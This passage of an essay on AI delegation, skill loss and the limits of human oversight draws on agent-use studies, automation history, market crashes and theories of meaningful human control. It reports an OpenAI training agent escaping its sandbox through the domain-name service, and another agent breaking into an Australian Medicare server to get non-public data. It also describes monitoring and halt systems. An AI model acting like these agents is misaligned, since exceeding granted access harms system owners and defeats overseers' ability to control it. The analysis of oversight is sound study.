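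The study doesn't suggest that agents had taken over many consequential decisions by early 2026. Nearly half of their actions in those products were in software engineering, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People delegate some parts of a job much more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made roughly 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

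Anthropic offers an example of heavier delegation. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, agents that its employees were directing worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein discusses the report's estimates of how long employees would need just to read what their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 424 in engineering and research, which is about two and a half times the number of hours in a week. Much of that text is probably not worth reading, but someone has to decide which parts are, and people increasingly use more agents to do that.

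Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for writing instructions for agents, monitoring them, and building systems in which one agent reviews another. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. This could be a sign of healthy supervision, since a good manager doesn't read every email her staff send. The researchers also found no difference between agent-written code and code the same people had written by hand in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it. That is good evidence against a collapse in quality, but it misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

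A company that works like this would find it hard to go back. Even if an agent's hour were worth only a third of a person's, replacing six agent hours per employee hour would take two extra employees for each existing one. The company could give up some of the work instead. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. But the interviews at 58 companies suggest that the most valuable uses of AI often involve reorganising roles and workplaces around it, and a firm would have to reorganise again to reverse those changes.

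### Bainbridge's irony

Watching and intervening works only if the person watching can recognise trouble and knows how to respond. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can undermine both abilities. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated as much as they could because they considered human operators unreliable. They left the operators the tasks they could not automate, which tended to be the hardest.

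An operator in an automated plant mostly monitors the machinery and takes over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal operation. Yet the operator has had little practice, because the machinery normally does the work, and may have only a vague idea of what the process was doing just before it failed. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant often do well because they once ran it by hand, experience their successors lack. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

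Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers in 2025, and they described the same problem. The company calls it the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, and relying on Claude may wear those skills away. One senior engineer felt fairly safe because he mostly used AI where he already knew what a good answer looked like. He had learned to program "the hard way", much as the older generation Bainbridge described had run the plant by hand. He thought he would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning if he were earlier in his career.

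### What the skill studies found

The best-known evidence of skill loss with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors there still did some examinations without the AI, and the study compared these with examinations from before the AI arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, although all nineteen doctors were very experienced.

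The doctors may have got used to the highlights and searched less carefully without them. But this was an observational study, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also have caused the drop. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Three months is too short to show whether such an effect grows or wears off.

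Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems, though they mainly involve people learning a skill rather than experts who might lose one. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers tasks that required a programming library they didn't know, and randomly chose some to have access to an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of what a person supervising a coding agent has to do. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster either. However, participants who asked the assistant about concepts did well in the quiz.

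*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. Students who used a version designed to give hints but not answers did 127% better in practice than those without a chatbot, and about as well as them in the exam.

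But some studies have found that AI can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class on the same material, and in less time. The researchers tested them soon after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

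Much of the evidence on critical thinking is weaker. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use AI in office and professional work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But thinking less hard about tasks that the AI does well may be sensible, and people are not always good judges of how much they think.

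These studies suggest that using AI doesn't necessarily make people less skilled. People seem to learn less when the AI does the thinking for them, but can learn more when it makes them think for themselves. This is encouraging for schools, which can choose a tutor that withholds the answer, but less so for companies, which normally buy AI systems to get answers. A firm that paid for a slower tool so that its staff could learn would be at a competitive disadvantage, like the insurer that keeps review while its rival drops it.

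### A loop that could lock delegation in

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how loss of skill and further delegation might feed each other in government. Sahoo uses "policy myopia" for the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect less visible long-term risks. He imagines a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. In this world, AI systems help allocate public attention and money, and favour whatever looks most urgent. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison, so institutions delegate more. They then lose capacity as analysts who used to study long-term risks move to emergency work or leave. With fewer capable people, an institution finds it harder to contest the AI systems' decisions and has even more reason to delegate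 the next one.

In the end, people still vote and pass budgets, but the systems make the decisions that matter, according to values that people gave them decades earlier. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity can no longer recover after 15 to 20 years. If governments guarantee some attention to high-impact problems and let people challenge decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years but still happens. These dates follow from the assumptions of a mathematical model, not from observations of any government, so they shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

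The early links of the loop have the most support, although nearly all of it comes from software. At Anthropic, waiting for people slows the agents down, and the company has replaced much human approval with AI review. There is some evidence that delegation reduces individuals' capacity, but their institution may not lose capacity as a result. A ministry whose analysts lose skills can train them, hire others or keep better records. It is less certain that lower capacity makes decisions harder to contest, since that also depends on people's bargaining power. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in a real institution, with a loss of capacity leading it to delegate more and then lose more capacity.

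Employers may also have an incentive to preserve human expertise. In the Anthropic study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated each user's expertise in the task. Sessions with novices ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. When something went wrong, experts still reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 4% for novices. If expertise makes AI more useful, employers have a reason to pay for it. Managers at Anthropic already put more weight on judgement and autonomy when they hire. Demand for these skills would weaken Sahoo's loop, provided that employers also pay for people to acquire the judgement.

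Sahoo recommends that governments reserve some high-impact decisions for human deliberation even where AI would decide better, because the ability to deliberate "atrophies through disuse". Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand that they know Claude could do, for the same reason. A government that did this would have to accept some worse decisions now to stay able to make good ones later. That trade-off is easier to defend if officials can practise on past or simulated cases, where a mistake harms nobody.

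### Skills that societies can afford to lose

Societies have lost many skills without obvious harm. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most now leave that to the programming language. Several people in Anthropic's 2025 interviews expected the same to happen with writing code. One argued that people who worry about "getting rusty" assume programming will someday return to how it was before AI, and he didn't think it would. Another admitted his skills were declining but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to".

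Losing a skill matters mainly when people need it to judge the machine. A driver who can't repair an engine still notices when the car stops. But a doctor who can no longer spot adenomas can't tell a bowel with no growths from one where the AI has missed a growth. The patient feels well in either case, and cancer may not appear for years. An insurer's customers are somewhere in between. They will notice a refused claim, but may not know their policy well enough to tell that the refusal was wrong.

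Coding may be one of the skills that many people can do without. Anthropic found verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code for people in software occupations, and 29% for everyone else. The study describes an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can judge a program because she knows exactly which rules it must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. But success was judged from the transcript at the end of a session, so it leaves out faults that appear months later. The accountant also learned those rules by doing accounts, which AI may take over next.

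In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots need those skills to notice that the automation has gone wrong, so the physical ability to fly may last longer than the ability to tell when to use it. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people can't rely on the most important skills lasting longest.

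It also matters whether people have lost a skill or never had it. The engineer who expects his skills to come back may well be right, because he learned them once and could probably refresh them in weeks or months. A beginner whom nobody hired would need years of practice and someone to teach her. The fall in junior hiring may therefore be a greater danger than any decline in experts' skills. A profession could guard against it by keeping a fairly small group of people in full practice, able to check the machines and train others, but in a competitive market no single firm has much reason to pay for them.

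## When machines act faster than people can correct them

A profession that kept enough experts in practice would still need them to correct a mistake before it did serious harm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Machines already performed some tasks far faster than people, so people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished, when their criticism was no longer any use. Wiener compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react.

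Wiener's main example was harmless checkers programs that learned to play well enough to beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours. But he thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons. He concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Much of the later work on AI safety is about giving machines the right purpose, while the argument that AI could gradually erode human agency is more about whether people can still interrupt them.

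Wiener expected trouble whenever two controllers on very different time scales had to work together, whichever was faster, so a machine didn't have to be especially fast to cause the problem if the person overseeing it was slower. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

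### The parts of correction time

Premise 2 describes a speed mismatch between AI systems and the people who have to correct them. The human side of it is the correction time, which runs from an error to its reversal and has four parts:

T = T_detect + T_understand + T_decide + T_act.

Suppose a software update causes a benefits agency's AI agent to stop paying rent support to people with two jobs. Someone has to notice that payments have stopped, trace the fault to the update, get a manager to approve undoing it, and then restore the old version and pay the arrears. If tenants take three weeks to complain and the other steps take two days, a faster way to shut off the agent would barely shorten the delay.

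Wiener illustrated some of these parts too. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles but be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position. An operator with a working off switch but no information has the same problem. In the fable, the sorcerer's apprentice can see that the enchanted broom is flooding the house, but he might still have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop it.

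The four parts don't have to come in order. The agency could suspend the update as soon as complaints rose and look for the cause afterwards. But stopping a system doesn't reverse what it has already done, and a tenant who lost her home in the third week won't get it back when the payments resume.

Correction can fail because a single error runs for too long or because there are too many actions for anyone to review. Faster reviewers help with both problems, but their other remedies differ.

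### More actions than anyone can review

In an example with invented numbers, an organisation has 10,000 AI agents that each take one consequential action a minute, or 600,000 actions an hour in total. A reviewer who needs two minutes to check an action can check 30 an hour, so 100 reviewers can check 3,000, or 0.5% of the total. To check everything, the organisation would need 20,000 reviewers, two for every agent. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers never miss an error in what they check.

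Checking 0.5% of actions can quickly reveal a frequent problem if the reviewers choose the actions at random. Suppose one action in a thousand is wrong. The agents then make 600 mistakes an hour, and the reviewers can expect to see three of them. They have only about a 5% chance of seeing none in a given hour, so they will probably learn very soon that something is wrong. But about 597 mistakes will still get through each hour. And if the agents take only one disastrous action all year, the reviewers have a 1 in 200 chance of seeing it.

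An organisation can improve on random checks by having software pick out the riskiest actions. The reviewers then depend on the software to recognise risk, and they can still fall behind. If they can review 3,000 actions an hour and a busy period raises the number flagged to 3,300, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After ten hours, each newly flagged action waits an hour for a reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

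OpenAI already filters its agents' work in this way. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is a substantial amount, but it grows in proportion to the number of agents, and a company can buy more computing power much more easily than it can hire 20,000 reviewers.

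Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, doesn't trust agents to monitor one another. He thinks one person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and he wants to outlaw large swarms. His example is from September 2026, when OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. With one supervisor for every ten agents, OpenAI would have needed a thousand people to monitor them.

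But nobody had to follow 10,000 agents to trust the solution, because a computer could quickly check the finished proof. The agents might have tried many bad ideas along the way without affecting the result. Establishing how they had reached it was much harder and took much longer. Davenport notes that OpenAI said it "couldn't rule out" that the agents had accessed data from a researcher who was close to a solution. The company has denied seeing his unpublished work, and the dispute over credit continued after the mathematics was settled.

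Few consequential decisions can be checked automatically, as a mathematical proof can. Reid and colleagues describe software engineering as an exception, because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and in long-range planning there may be no correct answer to compare it with. So the number of agents is a poor guide to whether people can oversee them. Ten agents that draft legal opinions could need more human attention than ten thousand that look for a proof, because software can check the proof.

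### Errors that grow while people respond

Delay is most dangerous when the error grows in the meantime. Engineers who design control systems have studied this problem in detail, and a simple version fits on one line. Let *x*(*t*) be the size of an error at time *t*. Left alone, it grows at a rate *a*. People correct it in proportion to its size, with strength *k*, but they respond to its size as it stood a time *T* ago:

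dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T).

The error can die away only if

aT < 1.

An error that grows at rate *a* doubles every 0.69/*a* units of time, so the condition requires a delay shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. With a longer delay, no value of *k* will work. N. D. Hayes proved the exact conditions for equations of this kind in *Roots of the Transcendental Equation Associated with a Certain Difference-Differential Equation* (1950). Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008) explains more generally how delay limits what a controller can do.

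Someone who responds to old information keeps correcting after the error has gone and creates a new one in the opposite direction. In a shower with a slow hot tap, for example, you turn up the heat, feel no change and turn it up further, and a moment later the water is scalding. A gentle correction avoids overshooting, but it also has to be strong enough to outpace the growth of the error.

If an error doubles every day and people respond half a day late, they can succeed with any response strength *k* from 1 to about 3.9 times the growth rate *a*. If they respond a full day late, the upper limit falls to about 1.7 times *a*, which leaves much less room for misjudgement. At a delay of 1.44 days, the two limits meet, and any response weak enough to avoid wild swings is too weak to stop the growth.

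The equation illustrates why delay matters, but it is not a model of a society. Social errors don't keep doubling forever, and people don't respond in proportion to them. People can also sometimes switch a system off, which stops the growth immediately but leaves the damage already done. That damage may still be large, because an error that doubles every hour is over a thousand times its original size after ten hours.

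Prediction relaxes the limit. Someone who knows how fast an error grows and remembers which corrections are already on their way can estimate the error's current size and respond to that rather than to outdated information. With a perfect forecast, the delay would no longer limit *aT*. A person used to the shower does something similar by turning the tap once and waiting. But forecasting requires a good understanding of the process, and people understand it least when an AI system does something they have never seen before.

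### The Flash Crash

Some of the best-documented cases of automated systems acting faster than people can correct them come from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

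At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In the fourteen seconds up to 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

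At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price had fallen more than 5% in the previous four and a half minutes. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

No person could have found the cause in five seconds. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and people still dispute how much blame belongs to the large sale. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Understanding the cause was therefore by far the longest part of the correction time, and the pause worked because it didn't require that understanding. It gave buyers, many of them computers, a few seconds to return to the market.

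The pause applied only to the futures contract, but many individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop automatically when prices moved abnormally. Each stop made sense for the individual firm, but together they removed many of the remaining buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges could later cancel those trades because they had a complete record of who had bought what. An agency would find it much harder to reverse thousands of evictions.

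### Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order triggered it. The old code kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough shares.

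After the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The company lost about $10 million a minute on average.

Well before that, from about 8 o'clock, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault. But the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong and tried to find the cause while the trading system kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which set the old code running there too.

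Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which could have saved the firm if an automatic control had enforced it. Instead, the firm ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, they would have passed $2 million in under a second.

### Stops that people set in advance

The exchange's pause and Knight's unenforced limit both concern a harmful state that people can define with a number. They can decide in advance that no price should move more than a set amount within a set time, or that no account should hold more than $2 million. A computer then only has to detect that state and act, and people can investigate the cause afterward. A market pause of this kind is often called a circuit breaker, after the device that cuts off the current when a wire carries too much.

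A benefits agency could also have a circuit breaker that suspends its AI system if daily refusals rise to twice the usual level. This would catch a sudden fault like Knight's, but not a system that refused the wrong people at the usual rate. Circuit breakers are much better at stopping familiar kinds of failure than at detecting new ones. The agency could add separate limits for disabled claimants or for people with two jobs, but only if someone had already thought of those groups.

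People also have to know that stopping is safe. Traders can usually wait five seconds, or even a day, but if a benefits agency halts every payment, recipients fall behind on rent. The agency would do better to suspend refusals and keep paying existing claims, even though it will overpay some people. Switching off software that controls a power grid or an aircraft may be the most dangerous option, so designers have to prepare a simpler system that can take over.

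An automatic stop can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot on the internet, although its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in, should have prevented this. The agent got out through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

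Detection therefore took less than a tenth of the correction time. The published times don't show how much of the rest staff spent understanding the alert, deciding what to do or finding a way to stop the run. But under rules it had published in August, OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert was top priority, the run lasted about two hours longer than it should have.

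OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for the last step. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system itself breaks down. That is impressively fast for research infrastructure of this size, but it excludes the time taken to reach the decision. OpenAI's August rules aimed for an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system found something suspicious, followed by up to 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the 35 seconds would make up about 1% of the total, and an agent that took one action a minute could take sixty more before it stopped.

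A halt also works only on machines that the person ordering it controls. Stan cites Bloomberg reporting that large models run across many data centres to avoid any single point of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. Her article also mentions that California's governor has ordered officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The September incident suggests that regular checks are at least as important as having the switch.

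### The breach that nobody noticed

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that holds statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a different government body, it found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

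Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
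| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

A 35-second halt would have made no difference, because the agent had finished long before anyone knew about the breach, which took up to 54 days to detect. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and that volume probably caused much of the delay.

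The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had recorded the breach but the agency that could repair the website didn't know about it. Someone with worse intentions could presumably have used the same flaw during that time. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's security staff checked once a day, and they took almost 36 hours to see the message. They then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw.

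Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

In this case, the organisation that knew about the error and the one that had to correct it were on different continents. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents act across organisational boundaries, no single organisation may be able to control the resulting failures. In such cases, a duty to report breaches within a few days might shorten the correction time more than any technical improvement. It wouldn't help with the first 54 days, though, because the company hadn't yet found the breach.

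### Decisions that can wait

One objection to this argument is that most consequential decisions don't need to be fast. A court can take a week over a sentence, and a central bank can take a month over interest rates. If an AI system decides on a pension in a second, the agency can still hold the decision for a day before it takes effect. On this view, the speed mismatch arises mainly because people choose to let machines act immediately.

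The objection is a good one, especially where the problem is delay, but it is weaker where the problem is volume. If the organisation with 10,000 agents held every action for 24 hours, 14.4 million actions would be waiting at any time, and its 100 reviewers would still check only 0.5% of them.

Holding decisions for a day and checking a random sample work much better together. If one action in a thousand were wrong, reviewers would probably discover the problem within an hour or two, before any action in that batch took effect. The organisation could then withdraw the whole batch and look for the cause, so the 597 mistakes an hour that reviewers would otherwise have missed would harm nobody. Rare mistakes would still get through, as would any that reviewers couldn't recognise, but the wait would give the people affected a chance to object. For pensions, visas and benefit refusals, a day's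 delay seems a fairly minor drawback for this protection.

Waiting does more harm when an opponent sets the pace. A company that needs a person's approval before it blocks an intruder may lose its data before the approval comes. OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models. Armed forces face the same pressure in missile defence. In these fields, people can still set limits in advance and review what happened afterwards, but they can't expect to approve each action.

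Market competition forces speed in a different way. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim examined brief price differences between two investments that both follow the S&P 500. Traders can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. A typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but 7 milliseconds by 2011, because traders had become faster. The profit from each opportunity had hardly changed. A firm that waited would have lost the trade to a rival, while the industry as a whole gained very little from the extra speed.

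Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges stop trading continuously and instead hold an auction about every tenth of a second. Being a millisecond faster would then rarely help a trader. Traders have to compete on speed only because the exchange's rules reward it, and the exchange or its regulator can change those rules. Similarly, a law could require the two insurers that dropped human review to wait a day before a refusal took effect.

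Many other uses of AI involve no race. For example, nobody needed the figures on Australian medical spending by five in the morning. Nevada's employment department has no rivals to keep up with, so it could use some of the hours its AI tool saves to check more carefully.

A leading AI company can slow down for a few weeks after a serious incident, but it is much less certain that it could do so for a year while its rivals carried on. OpenAI, which competes with several other developers, paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and stopped work on its most capable models again after the September escape. It wrote that the security work after the first incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

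Regulators can sometimes move quickly. The SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares about five weeks after the Flash Crash, well before it had finished explaining what went wrong. It already knew clearly what harm it wanted to prevent, and it had legal authority over exchanges that had the technology to prevent it. A government that wanted to slow down AI agents across an economy would first have to establish most of these conditions.

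## What makes human oversight meaningful

Slowing a decision down helps only if someone can use the extra time to correct it. Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, approve, override or stop an AI system. It is meaningful when those people have the information, competence, time and power to change the outcome. Premise 3 is that they will tend to lose these, leaving oversight in name only.

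### From weapons to office software

The word "meaningful" came into this debate from arms control. In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over attacks by autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action.

Opponents of autonomous weapons had different concerns. Some doubted that a machine could tell a civilian from a fighter. Some thought it wrong for any machine, however accurate, to hold power over life and death. Others feared that nobody would be responsible if a machine killed the wrong people. All of them could support the new phrase "meaningful human control", and so could many governments. Denmark, for example, said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control.

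Agreement on "meaningful human control" was easier because nobody had settled what the phrase required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of it, and so didn't know which laws or designs should follow. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that the phrase has nonetheless spread to many other contexts, where people use it for the kind of control that prevents "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

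The role of the human "in the loop" also comes from several fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where an operator prevents harm; to weapons policy, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where a person's feedback trains the system. Someone who uses an AI agent at work may now do all three at once while trying to do their own job.

### Control and oversight

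Human oversight differs from human control, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A system is under human control if it responds to human reasons and someone is responsible for what it does. It is under human oversight if someone monitors it and can intervene.

A factory robot in a locked cage, with a switch that cuts the power when anyone opens the gate, can be under control without oversight. Nobody is watching it, but its engineers understand it and answer for it. A system can also have oversight without being under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A supervisor could have watched that program all day, ready to switch it off, and it would still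 not have responded to the difference between the animals.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their two conditions for meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors when someone outside needs help isn't responsible for staying in, because the phobia doesn't respond to reasons. Victims of brainwashing aren't responsible for what it makes them do, because the process isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines.

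The first condition is **tracking**, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. If a commander wants to spare children, a weapon tracks that reason if it would detect children whenever they were near the target, would not report them when they were absent, and would call off the attack if it found them. It doesn't have to be perfect, but people have to decide how reliable it must be. The snow-spotting program fails the test because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

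The relevant reasons can come from people other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws that a legislature has passed, even if its passenger has a more relaxed view of them. The reasons can also be bad ones. If a commander seeking a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that can't spare civilians, the attack is unlawful but still under meaningful human control.

The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person may have acted much earlier. For example, a drunk driver can't control the car properly at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

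Tracing requires the same person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander is responsible for how it is used. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, because neither the programmers nor the commander has both kinds of understanding.

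The main difficulty with this theory is deciding which reasons are "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether a system meets the tracking condition. A benefits ministry that wants to save money and claimants who want fair decisions could agree on every fact about a piece of software and still dispute whether it is under control. They can use the theory to identify what they disagree about, but someone still has to decide whose reasons count.

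### Four conditions for an overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions under which the person overseeing a system reduces its risks. The paper uses "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that isn't connected to anything is only a "pseudo-option". A button that halts a whole production line at great expense is a real option, however unattractive.
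- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software might meet the other three conditions and use the position to reject applicants of colour.

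The first three conditions are also required for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Too little time can undermine these conditions, although time is not one of them. An overseer with a few seconds may not learn what is wrong, and she may not be able to press the button before the chance to intervene passes.

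### An official with ten seconds

Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to claimants who miss an appointment, unless they were in hospital. Its software finds the missed appointments and recommends which payments to stop, but it can't read attached letters. An official has ten seconds to approve or reject each recommendation and handles about 2,000 a day. To reject one, she has to fill in a form that takes ten minutes. One claimant has sent a letter from a hospital.

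| Condition | Does the arrangement meet it? |
|---|---|
| Tracking | No. The payment stops whether or not the claimant was in hospital. |
| Tracing | Probably not. The developers know that the software ignores letters but expect officials to read them. The official accepts responsibility but thinks the software has read them. |
| Causal power | Yes, as long as the agency acts on her rejections. |
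| Epistemic access | No. She has no time to open the letter. |
| Self-control | Doubtful, after the first few hundred cases. |
| Fitting intentions | Under strain. One rejection takes as long as sixty approvals. |

Human oversight can be meaningful even when there is little time to decide. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone sees a factory robot about to hit a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Ten seconds, or even one, can be enough when the danger is visible at a glance. The official, however, has to read a document to find the evidence she needs.

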